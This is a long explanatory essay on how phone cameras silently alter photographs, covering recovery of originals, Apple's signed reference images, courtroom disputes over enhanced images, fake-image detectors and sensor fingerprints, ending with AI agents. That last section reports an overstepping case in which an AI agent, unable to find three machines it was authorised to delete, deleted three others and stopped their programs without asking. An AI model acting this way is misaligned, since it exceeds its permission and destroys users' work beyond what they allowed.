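2. Reverting brings back an earlier file that the software kept. When someone edits a picture in Apple's Photos app, the app keeps the previous version, and a Revert button restores it.
3. Recovering means getting back what the camera had before its own processing. This is impossible with most phone photographs because the phone kept only the result.

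A Revert button can give false reassurance because it only restores the first picture the phone saved, which may already contain processing errors. Someone who suspects that a sign in a photograph has a wrong letter might tap Revert, see the same letter and conclude that it was really on the sign.

Text is the easiest content to restore because the original takes up almost no space. An iPhone keeps the alerts it summarizes, and a mail program keeps the full message. Live calls are the hardest to restore because the phone processes the speaker's voice as it sends it, so the original is lost unless somebody records the unprocessed microphone audio.

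Photographs fall in between, and the main obstacle to keeping the originals is their size. An uncompressed frame of 12 million pixels, recorded at 12 bits each, takes up 18 MB. A burst of eight takes up 144 MB, so a thousand photographs, each made from such a burst, would need 144 GB, more than many phones can hold. Compression would reduce this, but keeping every frame of every burst would still take a lot of storage.

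### Raw files and simpler cameras

Many phones can save a raw file, which holds image data from before the camera has finished processing it. The photographer can then choose the white balance, tone and sharpening on a computer. Generative steps usually come near the end of processing, so a raw file is likely to predate them.

Kherraz (2025) points out in *On-Device Watermarking* that cameras process pictures so heavily that even a raw file is almost never the sensor's direct output. Apple's ProRAW format, for example, includes the results of merging several frames. The merging helps a photographer who wants a clean picture to edit, but not someone who wants to know what the sensor recorded in a single exposure.

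Halide, an iPhone camera app, gets closer to giving users the unprocessed original. Its Process Zero mode skips the phone's standard image processing and develops the picture from raw sensor data (Sandofsky, *Process Zero*, 2024). Users can also choose Apple's standard processing or a reduced version of it, according to iClarified's *Halide Camera App Introduces 'Process Zero' to Skip Standard iPhone Image Processing* (2024). Process Zero photos come with digital negatives, which the app can redevelop at a different exposure, often recovering detail in the shadows or highlights. The App Store's *Halide Mark III* listing shows that the current version still has the mode.

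Sandofsky says the mode produces photos with more detail. That is plausible in daylight, when noise removal can erase fine texture for little benefit. In dim light, the user loses the benefit of merging, and a grainy picture of a dark room may show less than the phone's usual version. Despite the slogan "zero AI", the app still has to estimate two of the three colour values for each pixel.

Raw files and Process Zero require the photographer to plan ahead, so they suit people who already know that phones alter pictures and expect a particular picture to matter. But silent processing causes the most trouble when someone takes an ordinary picture and only later needs to know what was actually written on a sign or number plate.

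### Storing a way back inside the picture

Masud and colleagues, who found that AI enhancement could turn "mail" into "mall", designed a recovery method that doesn't require the user to plan ahead. The camera briefly holds two versions of the picture, one from just before the generative step and one from after it. It saves the finished picture as usual, along with two very small neural networks that can estimate the earlier version from it.

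Masud and colleagues describe these steps:

1. Engineers train an encoder and a decoder together on many pairs of pictures from before and after the same kind of processing. They train one encoder for enlarged photographs, another for enlarged text and a third for brightened pictures, and then fix the encoders' weights.
2. When somebody takes a picture, the encoder converts *y* into 64 numbers for each pixel, which describe what the picture looks like there.
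3. The decoder takes those 64 numbers and the pixel's position, and estimates how much the generative step changed the pixel's red, green and blue values.
4. The camera tunes the decoder to this one picture. It subtracts the estimated changes from *y*, compares the result with the real *x* at about 65,000 randomly chosen pixels, and adjusts the decoder's weights to reduce the squared error. It does this 1,000 times.
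5. The camera saves the weights of both networks in the file's metadata. It no longer needs *x*.

Anyone who has the file can then calculate

*x̂* = *y* − Θ(*p*, Φ(*y*))

where Φ is the encoder, Θ is the decoder, *p* is the pixel's position and *x̂* is the estimate of the earlier picture. The networks have about 45,000 weights between them. At four bytes each, these take up 180 KB, whatever the size of the picture.

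With about 13,000 weights, the decoder is far too small to memorise a 12-megapixel photograph, which has 36 million colour values. It has to learn general rules, such as that the generative step made a certain kind of edge too sharp. Because the training uses squared error, with no reward for realism, it does little to encourage the decoder to invent new detail while removing the old. Where the decoder can't determine the original detail, it should produce a blur.

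### How close is the recovered picture?

The researchers measured accuracy by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels. For ordinary pictures, whose colour values run from 0 to 255, the formula is

PSNR = 20 log₁₀(255/*e*)

where *e* is the root-mean-square error, a measure of how far the recovered values typically are from the true ones. A higher score is better, and every 6 dB halves the error. At 30 dB the typical error is about 8 steps out of 255, and at 36 dB it is about 4.

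The table compares the method with "blind" recovery, in which a much larger network (64 MB) estimates *x* from the finished picture alone. The last column shows the method's scores as errors.

| Processing to reverse | Blind recovery | With stored weights | Typical error with stored weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs enlarged by AI | 32.25 dB | 32.96 dB | 5.7 steps |
| Text enlarged by AI | 27.22 dB | 31.26 dB | 7.0 steps |
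| Dark pictures brightened by AI | 23.04 dB | 36.34 dB | 3.9 steps |

For ordinary photographs, information about the individual picture raised the score by only 0.7 dB. It helped much more with text and dark pictures, where many different originals could have led to the same result. For instance, a brightened picture doesn't show exactly how dark the scene was. The score for dark pictures is also misleadingly high, because their original values are low. An error of four steps is hardly visible in a bright sky, but it can hide a pattern that is only a few steps brighter than black.

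An average over the whole picture is a poor measure of what users care about most. If the recovery gets a hundred pixels completely wrong, that could turn an "i" into an "l", but it would lower a 12-megapixel picture's score from 35 dB by only about 0.1 dB. It would be more useful to test how many altered words and numbers people can read correctly after recovery.

The examples are encouraging but few, and some are hand-picked. The method restored "mail" and a bag's missing strap, and made a QR code readable again. On the licence plate where "GQB" had become "608", it recovered a close match to the original letters.

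The method may have particular trouble recovering letters that enhancement has changed. Removing the encoder's 64 numbers lowered the score for photographs from 32.96 to 28.61 dB, while removing the pixel's position lowered it by only 0.2 dB. The decoder therefore relies mainly on what the picture looks like around each pixel. If enhancement has turned an "i" into an "l" on a page full of real "l"s, the false letter may look much like the others.

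Even a perfect recovery would return only the picture from just before the generative step, after the phone had already merged and cleaned it. If a distant licence plate was a smudge in that picture, the user would get the smudge back, which is still valuable because it shows that the camera never recorded the number.

### What the method needs from the manufacturer

Only the camera holds the unprocessed original, so the manufacturer has to build in the recovery method. The method can't help with photographs that people have already taken, and an outside app can add it only if the phone gives the app access to the original.

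Tuning the decoder also takes time and energy. It took about three seconds per picture on an Nvidia V100, a powerful graphics processor, and the researchers did not test it on a phone. A V100 draws up to about 300 watts, so three seconds use at most about 900 joules, nearly 2% of the energy in a 14 watt-hour phone battery. Phone chips should need less energy for the same work, but the battery drain would still matter to somebody taking a hundred pictures at a wedding. A phone could keep *x* temporarily and tune the decoder overnight while charging.

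Masud and colleagues leave protection against tampering to others, but mention encryption and hiding the data inside the picture as options. Without protection, a forger could replace the stored weights with ones that "recover" a scene that never existed. An app can also strip the weights, like other metadata, when someone shares the picture. Cropping or recompressing the picture could cause errors too, because the encoder would no longer receive the pixels the camera used for tuning.

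Saving *x* as a second picture would be more accurate and much easier, but it would take up more space. The researchers tried a compromise, storing the difference between the two pictures as a heavily compressed JPEG. This scored 27.44 dB at 181 KB and 34.67 dB at 416 KB, both below the 35.12 dB their own method scored on the same 12-megapixel pictures.

### Marking suspect pixels

Abhijith Punnappurath, one of the researchers, had earlier worked with other colleagues on a simpler idea. The camera would save a mask, with one bit for each pixel, showing which parts of the picture the AI might have invented. A viewer could then see that a licence plate was doubtful, but not what it had looked like before processing.

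Masud and colleagues tested the two ideas together. They made a mask of every pixel that had changed by more than a set amount, saved it with the networks' weights, and tuned the decoder only on those pixels. The file carried 401 KB of extra data and scored 30.28 dB, which made it larger and less accurate than a file with the weights alone.

A mask could still be useful as a warning, although this result counts against using one to help with recovery. Most people won't compare two versions of every photograph, and a highlighted patch would show them where to look. But it is hard to choose how large a change the software should mark. If the threshold is low, the mask will cover every sharpened leaf and brick, and if it is high, the mask may miss a faint stroke that turns one letter into another.

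The decoder estimates how much each pixel changed, so a phone might not need to store a separate mask. A photo app could highlight the places where that estimate is large and show the recovered version when the user taps one.

### Apple Reference Image

Apple's method starts earlier, at the sensor. The iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max can take what Apple calls a reference image alongside the ordinary photograph. Apple compares it to a digital negative that shows whether anyone has edited the picture. The feature is off by default, so the owner has to turn it on in the camera settings and then choose the Reference mode before taking the picture. 9to5Mac reported from a test version that photographs taken in the normal mode lack the information needed to authenticate them later.

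Apple (2026) explains the design in a technical paper. In Reference mode, the sensor restarts in a special state and signs the pixel data immediately after capture, before the operating system receives it. The sensor's own software can't change the data. The Secure Enclave, an isolated security processor inside the phone's main chip, signs details that come from outside the sensor, such as the focal length and the limits of any digital zoom.

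The phone also records when the picture was taken without relying on its own clock, which an owner could set to any date. It collects a signed time stamp from Apple every 15 minutes on average and requests another after the picture. The photograph must have been taken between the two. According to TechSpot's *Apple details how the iPhone 18 Pro can cryptographically prove a photo* (2026), an offline phone can add the second stamp later, but this lengthens the interval.

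The result is a file that the phone keeps beside the ordinary photograph. To turn it into a picture, the owner sends it to Private Cloud Compute, Apple's servers for processing personal data that Apple says even its own staff can't see. According to Rechsteiner (2026), in *«Apple Reference Image»*, software there first checks the signatures and confirms that the sensor and the Secure Enclave belong to the same phone. A neural network then scores how closely the data match the physical behaviour of a real sensor. Finally, the servers develop the data into a JPEG and sign it.

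A reference image is still processed. Apple describes the steps as "including demosaicing, tone mapping, and compression" (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *Apple Reference Image*). None of these steps is generative, and outside experts can inspect the software. Rechsteiner expects the pictures to look duller than people are used to, because they get only basic processing.

The owner can compare the reference image with the ordinary photograph in the Photos app on an iPhone, iPad or Mac running this year's software. If processing has turned the word "mail" into "mall", the owner can see the change. Apple designed the feature to prove that photographs are authentic, but it may be just as useful to owners who want to know what their phone has changed.

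However, Apple lists the feature only for the main camera, not for the 4x telephoto lens. Phones most need to fill in missing detail at long zoom, so the owner can't get a reference image for the pictures that most need checking. At launch, people in the EU could view reference images but not take them, and the feature was not available in China.

According to Rechsteiner, once the phone has received the developed picture, it moves the signed sensor data to the folder of deleted photos and removes it after 30 days unless the owner saves it. An owner who does nothing keeps the developed JPEG but loses the data closest to what the sensor recorded.

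### Privacy and the price of keeping originals

A camera's signature can help identify the photographer. If each camera has its own key, somebody could match anonymous pictures to ones signed with the same key and posted under a real name. Kherraz warns that this could endanger journalists. Many cameras could share one key, but a thief who extracted it could then sign fakes that appeared to come from any of them. Kherraz prefers to give each camera a set of keys and have it pick one at random for each picture.

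Apple signs the finished pictures itself, so outsiders can't tell whether two came from the same phone. It can still revoke a single fraudulent picture or every picture from a compromised sensor. But photographers have to trust Apple's servers, and developers objected that the system depends on Apple's cloud and that someone can photograph a screen (InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026)). A photographer who doesn't want to upload a sensitive picture can leave it undeveloped on the phone indefinitely.

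Keeping originals also creates a simpler privacy risk. People edit photographs to remove a bystander, an address or a scar, and the original still shows what they removed. Phones should let owners keep an original without automatically sending it to everyone who receives the edited picture. The same applies to recovery data inside a file if it can undo face smoothing that the owner preferred.

Phones would need less extra storage if they kept originals only when they are likely to matter. Keeping a second copy of every picture would double the space photographs take up. If a phone used a generative model for one picture in twenty and kept a second copy only of those, its photographs would take up about 5% more space. Apple already trades storage for detail in ordinary pictures. Since the iPhone 15, its camera app has saved 24-megapixel photographs by default, which Apple told developers take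 up about 50% more space than 12-megapixel ones.

Above 30x zoom, the Pixel 10 Pro already saves an unenhanced copy alongside the enhanced photo, and its owners don't have to plan ahead or upload anything. The unenhanced copy is an ordinary picture that anyone can open, although it has still been through the phone's other processing. Samsung and Apple could do the same whenever their cameras add generated detail. The owner would then have both versions, but someone who received only the enhanced one still couldn't compare the two.

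## What is a phone photograph worth as evidence?

Courts and newsrooms usually see only the version of a photograph that someone sends them. They need to know whether the picture fairly shows the scene and what has happened to the file since the photo was taken. Silent processing makes both questions harder to answer. A phone may have changed the picture before its owner first saw it, so the owner can honestly swear that nobody has edited it.

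### What a court asks

US courts have long applied the same basic principles to recordings as to other evidence, according to Sabatino (2026). A recording has to be authentic and relevant, and it must not prejudice the jury unfairly.

Photographs are usually easy to authenticate in court. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 901, the side offering a picture needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the picture is what that side claims. Someone who was there can usually provide that evidence by testifying that the photograph shows what they saw.

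Such testimony is limited to what the witness saw. Someone who photographs a departing car at 60x zoom can confirm the street, the colour of the car and the time of day. But they probably zoomed in because they couldn't read the number plate, so they can't confirm the characters in the picture. Their testimony may still get the whole photograph admitted, including characters that no person saw.

News editors rarely have sworn testimony, but they can contact the photographer, ask for the original file and look for other pictures of the same event. Other pictures are the most useful check on silent processing, because a second phone in a different place is unlikely to add the same false detail. The original file helps less because the phone has already processed it.

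How much a silent change matters depends on what the picture has to prove.

| Silent change | Seldom matters for | Can matter for |
|---|---|---|
| Lightening shadows | Who was in the room | Whether a witness could have seen them in that light |
| Smoothing away noise | Where two cars stopped after a crash | Whether somebody's skin had a faint bruise or scratch |
| Correcting colour | What a label said | The colour of a car, or how old a bruise looks |
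| Generating detail at long zoom | Whether a lorry was on the bridge | The lorry's number plate or its driver's face |
| Blending frames of a group | Who came to the party | Who was looking at whom at a particular moment |

A smoothed sky matters to almost nobody, unless the case is about smoke.

Lawyers worried about digital pictures well before phones had good cameras. In *Can Juries Really Believe What They See?*, Witkowski (2002) argued that digital images differ enough from traditional photographs to need different treatment under the federal rules. One reason was compression, which later caused the Xerox errors.

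### The iPad at the Rittenhouse trial

The best-known courtroom argument about enlarging a picture was in November 2021, at the murder trial of Kyle Rittenhouse in Wisconsin. Rittenhouse had shot three people, killing two, on a night of protests in Kenosha. Prosecutors wanted to show drone footage of one of the killings and enlarge it with pinch-to-zoom on an iPad.

Engadget's *Rittenhouse defense incorrectly claims iPad pinch-to-zoom modifies footage* quotes the defence's objection that the iPad would be "creating what it thinks is there, not what necessarily is there". Woodward (2021), in *Kyle Rittenhouse trial*, reports that one defence lawyer said the software used "logarithms" to add pixels. Judge Bruce Schroeder ruled that the prosecution had to show that the footage was unaltered. He refused an adjournment and suggested that the prosecutors find an expert during a 15-minute recess,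 but they failed to find one.

Prosecutors showed the footage without zooming in. When the lead prosecutor asked Rittenhouse to confirm that it showed his gun raised, Rittenhouse replied, "I can't see it" (Court TV's *Blow up at Rittenhouse trial over enlarging photos and video*).

The next day the lawyers argued about a picture that a crime laboratory had enlarged. Schroeder told them he found the subject difficult (CTV News' *Blow up at Rittenhouse trial over enlarging photos and video*). He admitted the picture, let the defence question the laboratory's analyst in front of the jury, and left the jurors to decide how much weight to give it, according to Bauer of the Associated Press. He also warned the prosecution that a conviction would "fall like a house of cards" if the method later proved unreliable (NBC Chicago's *Rittenhouse Trial Judge Allows Jury to Weigh “Pinch-to-Zoom” Enlarged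 Image Evidence*). The jury acquitted Rittenhouse, so no appeal court ruled on the enlargement.

The defence was right that enlarging adds pixels. If two neighbouring pixels have brightness values of 100 and 140, simple enlarging software puts a pixel of 120 between them. This is called interpolation, and it makes a picture bigger and softer. It can blur the edge of a gun, but it can't add a gun based on what a model has learned about guns. Nobody showed that the iPad did anything more than interpolate.

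Schroeder still had a point when he said that an accurate enlargement on his own phone would not show that the crime laboratory's program was accurate. Grant Fredericks, a forensic video expert who was not involved in the trial, also thought the defence was right to challenge the prosecution's methods, according to Courthouse News. The defence's description seems to have been wrong about an iPad in 2021, but it would be a fair account of the Pixel's generative zoom today.

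### The enhanced video in *Puloka*

In March 2024, a court in Washington State ruled on software that generated detail. Joshua Puloka was on trial for killing three people at a sports bar, and a bystander had filmed about ten seconds of the shooting on an iPhone. The video was blurry, and the defence hired an expert to improve it with Topaz Video AI and Adobe Premiere Pro, according to Criminal Legal News' *When AI Invents the Pixels*.

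The defence's expert, Brian Racherbaeumer, was a film-maker with no forensic training. He testified that the tool sharpened fuzzy images and smoothed blocky edges (court documents reported in KING 5's *Judge blocks use of AI-enhanced video*). The state's expert, Fredericks, who had backed the objection in the Rittenhouse case, said the tool had added 16 times as many pixels as the original contained, using a method that no forensic video expert had reviewed (Mondaq's *Washington Court Rejects Novel Use of AI Enhanced Video in Trial*). He said it had also added information, removed artefacts, and altered shapes and colours.

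The altered shapes matter much more than the number of pixels, because the jury would have used those shapes to work out who did what. The pixel count is the weakest of these objections, since enlarging a picture fourfold in each direction gives 16 pixels for every original one, whether the software interpolates or generates new detail.

The court applied the Frye test, which requires that the relevant experts generally accept a new technique. Because the technique was new to criminal trials, the defence had to prove that acceptance, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Washington Court Rejects Novel Use of AI Enhanced Video in Trial*. Topaz was popular with filmmakers, but the court decided that the relevant experts were forensic video analysts, who had not accepted it (Duane Morris' *Artificial . . . evidence?*).

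Judge Leroy McCullough excluded the enhanced video. In the ruling, quoted by Gizmodo, he wrote that the tool used "opaque methods to represent what the AI model 'thinks' should be shown". He also expected the video to muddle eyewitness testimony and lead to a "trial within a trial".

The decision seems right, but it came from a trial court, so it doesn't bind other judges. It also concerned deliberate enhancement, which is the easier case because somebody chose the software, could name it in court and still had the earlier video for comparison. That earlier video had already been through an iPhone's automatic processing and Snapchat. The experts treated it as the original because it was the earliest version anyone had.

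If the bystander's phone had applied a similar model while recording, the defence would have had no enhancement to justify, and Fredericks would have had nothing to compare the result with. The jury might have seen the same invented edges without any hearing about them.

### Two draft rules

No federal rule of evidence deals specifically with AI, but a committee of judges and lawyers has drafted two.

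The first, Rule 707, concerns conclusions generated by software. The existing Rule 702 requires an expert's opinion to rest on sufficient facts and reliable methods, but a lawyer might avoid this requirement by presenting a program's output without calling an expert. *Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) quotes the version published for comment in August 2025, which would have held "machine-generated evidence" to the same standards if a witness giving that evidence would have to meet them.

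The committee decided in May 2026 not to go ahead with that version, its chair explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026). Most commenters thought that "machine-generated" covered too much. A new draft refers to artificial intelligence instead, requires notice to the other side, and normally requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. Other proof, such as convincing validation tests, could replace the expert only in exceptional circumstances.

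The new draft would need another round of public comment. Any version is more than three years from taking effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026). The committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether it needs the AI rules at all (Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*). Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project.

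Even if Rule 707 survives, it would probably not cover most phone photographs. According to Bexis (2025), the committee had in mind programs that analyse share trading or compare two works in a copyright dispute. An earlier draft was also meant to spare courts from arguing about simple, everyday scientific instruments, and a judge might well have counted a phone camera as one.

Generative zoom is a harder case. If an analyst told the jury that a smudged number plate read "608", the other side could ask how the analyst knew. A crisp "608" generated by a phone is the same kind of guess, but nobody will question the method unless they realise it is a guess.

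The second draft, Rule 901(c), concerns deepfakes. A party who says that generative AI has fabricated a picture, "in whole or in part", would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. The side offering the picture would then have to show that it is more likely than not authentic, which is a higher standard than usual. A witness's testimony alone would not normally be enough at that stage, because the witness might sincerely mistake a fake for a real picture.

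The words "in part" could cover a number plate that a phone has invented, although the committee was thinking of deliberate fakes. If a file's metadata records that the camera used generative AI, as it does for the Pixel's zoomed pictures, the challenger's lawyer could show the judge that record. Without such a record, the challenger has to explain what a phone did to a picture when the manufacturer hasn't published the method and the phone has deleted the sensor data.

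The committee is keeping Rule 901(c) in reserve because courts have seen few disputes about deepfakes. International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reports that only 15 of 931 judges surveyed (1.6%) had faced such a dispute. That is a sensible reason to wait on a deepfake rule, but it is weak evidence about silent processing, because people don't challenge changes they haven't noticed.

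### Can software tell a real photograph from a fake?

A judge or an editor who uses a detector to check whether a phone photograph is AI-generated might get the wrong answer. Most detectors look for statistical traces that image generators leave behind, and phones now process real photographs with related neural networks.

For *LAION-Mobile*, Von Stryk and Keuper (2026) collected about 935,000 phone photographs from the web. They tested eleven published detectors and their own variant of a published one on a sample of 9,115 photographs, or 738 for one slow detector. They counted a picture as real if a camera had captured a physical scene, whatever the phone then did to it, so flagging any of these photographs was an error.

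They also tested the detectors on a recent benchmark that mixes real and AI-generated pictures. They measured each detector's AUC, which is how often it gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen real picture. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Most of the detectors had AUCs above 0.9 in the papers that introduced them. On this benchmark, the highest was 0.624, and five detectors did worse than guessing.

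Someone has to choose the threshold above which a detector calls a picture fake. Von Stryk and Keuper set each threshold at the point where the detector wrongly flags real pictures as often as it misses fakes. They did this once with an old kind of AI-generated picture and once with the recent benchmark. The table shows five of the twelve detectors.

| Detector | AUC on recent fakes | Real phone photos flagged, old threshold | Real phone photos flagged, recent threshold |
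|---|---|---|---|
| RIGID-DINOv3 | 0.624 | 97.7% | 63.3% |
| UnivFD | 0.600 | 0.2% | 39.1% |
| IAPL | 0.505 | 2.1% | 89.3% |
| CNNDetection | 0.471 | 10.5% | 17.4% |
| Effort | 0.457 | 3.6% | 91.3% |

With the recent thresholds, the twelve detectors flagged between 17% and 91% of the genuine photographs. At its old threshold, UnivFD flags only 0.2% of genuine photographs, but it also catches almost none of the recent fakes. A company could truthfully advertise that 0.2% while selling a detector that is useless against current image generators.

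A stricter threshold limits the false alarms, but the detector then misses most fakes. When the researchers allowed each detector to flag 5% of the benchmark's real pictures, the best one, IAPL, caught 13.5% of the fakes. Suppose an editor runs it on 1,000 pictures, of which 100 are AI-generated:

- It flags about 14 of the 100 fakes.
- It also flags 45 of the 900 genuine pictures.
- Fewer than one in four of the flagged pictures is fake.
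- Among the 941 or so pictures it doesn't flag, about 9% are fake, compared with 10% before the test.

The editor therefore learns almost nothing from a clean result. A flag is more useful when the editor already has good reasons for suspicion, because it multiplies the odds that a picture is fake by 13.5/5, or 2.7. If half the pictures disputed in court were fake, a flag would raise the chance from 50% to 73%. That might justify a closer look, but it would not be enough for a conviction. These figures come from the benchmark, and the error rates on phone photographs could be higher.

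The researchers mostly tested published detectors with their original settings, so a newer commercial detector could do better. They did not test watermark detectors such as Google's.

### Are the phones to blame?

LAION-Mobile can't show that detectors fail because phones process pictures heavily, since most of its photographs come from phones too old to do much neural processing. The most common model is the iPhone 6, from 2014. Only 10.9% of the pictures come from phones that the researchers classed as using neural processing heavily, all released between 2018 and 2020. Only 212 pictures come from phones released in 2021 or later.

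Von Stryk and Keuper compared these heavily processed pictures with ones from older phones that used no neural processing. If the processing caused false alarms, pictures from the newer phones should have triggered more of them. Two of the twelve detectors flagged those pictures more often, but four flagged them less often and six showed no clear difference. Tiny-LaDeDa's false-alarm rate was 49 percentage points lower on the newer phones.

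Some detectors seem to mistake ordinary camera noise for a sign of AI, and newer phones remove more of that noise. This explanation fits the results, though the researchers didn't test it directly. It also isn't a reason to worry less about current phones, because some of them generate texture, while the first neural cameras mostly cleaned up and merged frames. The collection included hardly any pictures from phones that generate texture.

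LAION-Mobile followed up a small experiment by Keuper and Keuper, who tested several AI-image detectors on a few dozen pictures taken with an iPhone 13 mini and an iPhone 15 Pro. One detector, which looks for patterns in the fine detail, classified all the 13 mini's pictures as real in good light but only half in poor light, when the phone does more processing. It classified none of the 15 Pro's pictures as real.

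Other detectors didn't follow this pattern. One did slightly better in poor light, and another accepted every picture from the 13 mini and none from the 15 Pro. Keuper and Keuper also don't say how much processing their "RAW" files had already been through, which is the main thing a reader would want to know. In the much larger LAION-Mobile sample, scene brightness made little difference to ten of the twelve detectors. The small test is a good reason to photograph the same scenes with current phones, with and without processing, as von Stryk and Keuper plan to do.

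### Linking a picture to a phone

Forensic examiners have another method, which can help to establish where a picture came from. The pixels on a sensor differ very slightly in how strongly they respond to light, because manufacturing is never perfect. If a pixel should record brightness *x*, it records about

*y* = *x*(1 + *k*) + *n*

where *n* is random noise and *k* is a small error that stays the same in every picture. The values of *k* across the sensor form a pattern that can serve as the camera's fingerprint. To find it, an examiner takes many pictures with the phone, subtracts a smoothed copy from each, and averages what is left. The random noise mostly cancels and the fingerprint remains. The examiner then checks whether the disputed picture contains the same pattern.

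Merging frames can weaken the sensor's fingerprint. This pattern stays fixed to the sensor, but a hand-held phone moves between frames. When software aligns the scene across eight frames, it therefore misaligns the eight copies of the pattern.

Suppose the pattern changes brightness by half a step, the random noise is five steps, and the picture has a million pixels. In a single frame, the match is 0.5 × √1,000,000 / 5 = 100 times as strong as a typical chance match. Merging eight handheld frames reduces each copy of the pattern to an eighth of its strength but reduces the noise only by a factor of √8, so the match falls to about 35, which is still unmistakable. For a patch of 100 by 100 pixels, it falls from 10 to 3.5, which is much less convincing if the examiner has to try many possible positions. On a tripod, the copies would line up and merging would make the pattern clearer.

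Real phones also smooth, crop, enlarge and compress their pictures, and each step makes the pattern harder to find. In LAION-Mobile, false alarms were less common on newer phones, which suggests that these phones leave less of this fine residue. This evidence is indirect, because the study didn't test fingerprints.

Generated detail could also make a genuine photograph look like a forgery. Examiners can treat a patch without the fingerprint as a sign that somebody has pasted something in, but if a phone's own model has redrawn a number plate, that patch may lack the fingerprint too.

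A good match also proves less than a jury might think. It links the picture to a phone, but the phone's processing may have altered the number plate in the picture. Apple's signed reference images give stronger proof of a picture's history, but only if the owner turned the feature on before taking the picture.

### Calling genuine footage fake

Doubt about photographs can also help people who are guilty. Someone caught on video can say that AI made it, and that claim becomes more believable as people see more fakes. Legal scholars call this benefit the liar's dividend.

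*The Liar's Dividend*, first published in 2024 by the political scientists Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno, tested whether politicians gain support by falsely calling a real scandal fake. In five survey experiments, more than 15,000 American adults learned about real political scandals and then read a made-up response from the politician. When the scandal came from a written report, falsely calling the story fake won the politician more support than apologising or staying silent. When people saw video of the scandal, the same claim did little to help.

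That is encouraging for video, but the experiments predate today's video generators, and surveys about politicians may not predict how a jury treats a defendant. Silent processing also gives liars a better argument, because a lawyer can often say truthfully that AI has altered a phone photograph, and jurors may not realise that the AI only brightened the sky.

Courts can already limit such arguments. Furman's report cites a 2019 appeal in which judges upheld a decision to exclude a demonstration of how easy it is to fake a text message, because nothing connected the demonstration to the messages in the case. In a 2021 case, a court threw out a verdict for the defendant after a lawyer claimed, without basis, that the other side's videos were "manufactured".

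The draft deepfake rule would add to this protection by making the challenger produce evidence first. In the Rittenhouse trial, Schroeder did the reverse by giving the prosecution 15 minutes to disprove the defence's theory about iPads. If every vague doubt about a phone's software shifted the burden in this way, almost any phone photograph could be kept from a jury.

But putting the first burden on the challenger is hard on a driver whose number plate appears by mistake in somebody else's zoomed picture. The driver knows the car was elsewhere but can't show what the phone did. Courts could reduce this unfairness by asking anyone who relies on small details in a phone picture to hand over the file as the phone saved it, along with any unenhanced copy. For a Pixel picture taken above 30x, the unenhanced copy might show a grey smudge where the enhanced one shows a number.

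## What should people expect from assistants that act without being asked?

A phone that invents a licence number in a photo leaves its owner with a misleading picture. An agent, an AI system that carries out steps itself instead of only giving answers, could also attach that picture to an insurance claim and send it. Companies sell agents that edit files, write code and answer messages. These agents usually work from short instructions that leave out a lot, so they have to fill in the gaps, and they often do so without asking.

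An agent's actions are harder to undo than edits to a picture. Nobody can take back a message that someone else has read, and an agent that overwrites a file may leave no earlier version behind. Its work is also harder to check. Anyone can inspect a photograph, but after an agent has worked through forty files, most people will probably read only its closing report, which was written by the same software that made any mistakes.

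### Doing more than the user asked

In July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released GPT-5.6. OpenAI reported that the new models went beyond the user's intent in coding tasks more often than GPT-5.5 had. In one case from a simulation of the company's internal use, a user had authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three virtual machines (computers simulated in software), numbered 1, 2 and 3. The model couldn't find them where it looked, so it picked machines 5, 6 and 7 instead. Without asking, it stopped programs running on them and deleted working copies of code. It later reported that it might have destroyed unsaved work on machine 6.

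The user had given permission to delete, so a rule such as "get permission before deleting anything" would not have prevented this. But the permission covered three particular machines. The missing names were the best available sign that something was wrong.

OpenAI reports that its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. This is encouraging, but the comparison covers only the misbehaviour that OpenAI's checks can recognise. The company also began monitoring Astra whenever outside customers use it with tools.

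Users may not have noticed steady improvement. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that "mission creep" was common in the latest version, GPT-6.2 Astra, and that most feedback on it was negative. This is one commentator's impression, though OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also said the company had more work to do to make its models nice to work with.

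### What twenty edits do to a document

An agent can also damage the user's work while doing only what was asked. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measured how much damage builds up when people repeatedly hand over the same document. Checking every edit against a correct version would have required experts in dozens of fields, so the study used edits that a model could reverse. In one task, a model split an organisation's accounts into separate files by type of expense, and a fresh session then merged them back into a single list in date order. If both steps were faultless, the final document would match the original.

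The three Microsoft researchers set up 310 of these exercises in 52 fields, including accounting, recipes, music notation and crystallography. They used real documents and added related files that the model didn't need, like those in a real folder. Each of 19 models made ten round trips, or 20 edits, and nobody corrected their mistakes. Software written for each field then scored how closely the final document matched the original, with 100 for a perfect match. In a recipe, changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowered the score a lot, while changing it to 0.2 kg made no difference.

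The table shows the three best models and an older one. A serious failure is a round trip that lowers the score by at least ten points.

| Model | Score after 2 edits | Score after 20 edits | Runs with a serious failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 | 38% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 73.1 | 50% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 | 55% |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 14.7 | 96% |

The best three models lost an average of about 25 points, and all 19 lost an average of about 50. A few seriously failed edits caused about 80% of the total loss, and between those edits the models often returned the document almost intact.

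This pattern makes early checks misleading. GPT 5.4 got through the first round trip without a serious failure in 86% of runs, but 48% of those runs had one later. A user who carefully checked the first two edits, found no serious failure and stopped checking would have had about an even chance of missing a later one.

The kind of damage also changed as models improved. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest ones mostly kept it but introduced errors. A wrong amount in a list of the right length is much harder to notice than a missing page, as the owners of the Xerox scanners discovered.

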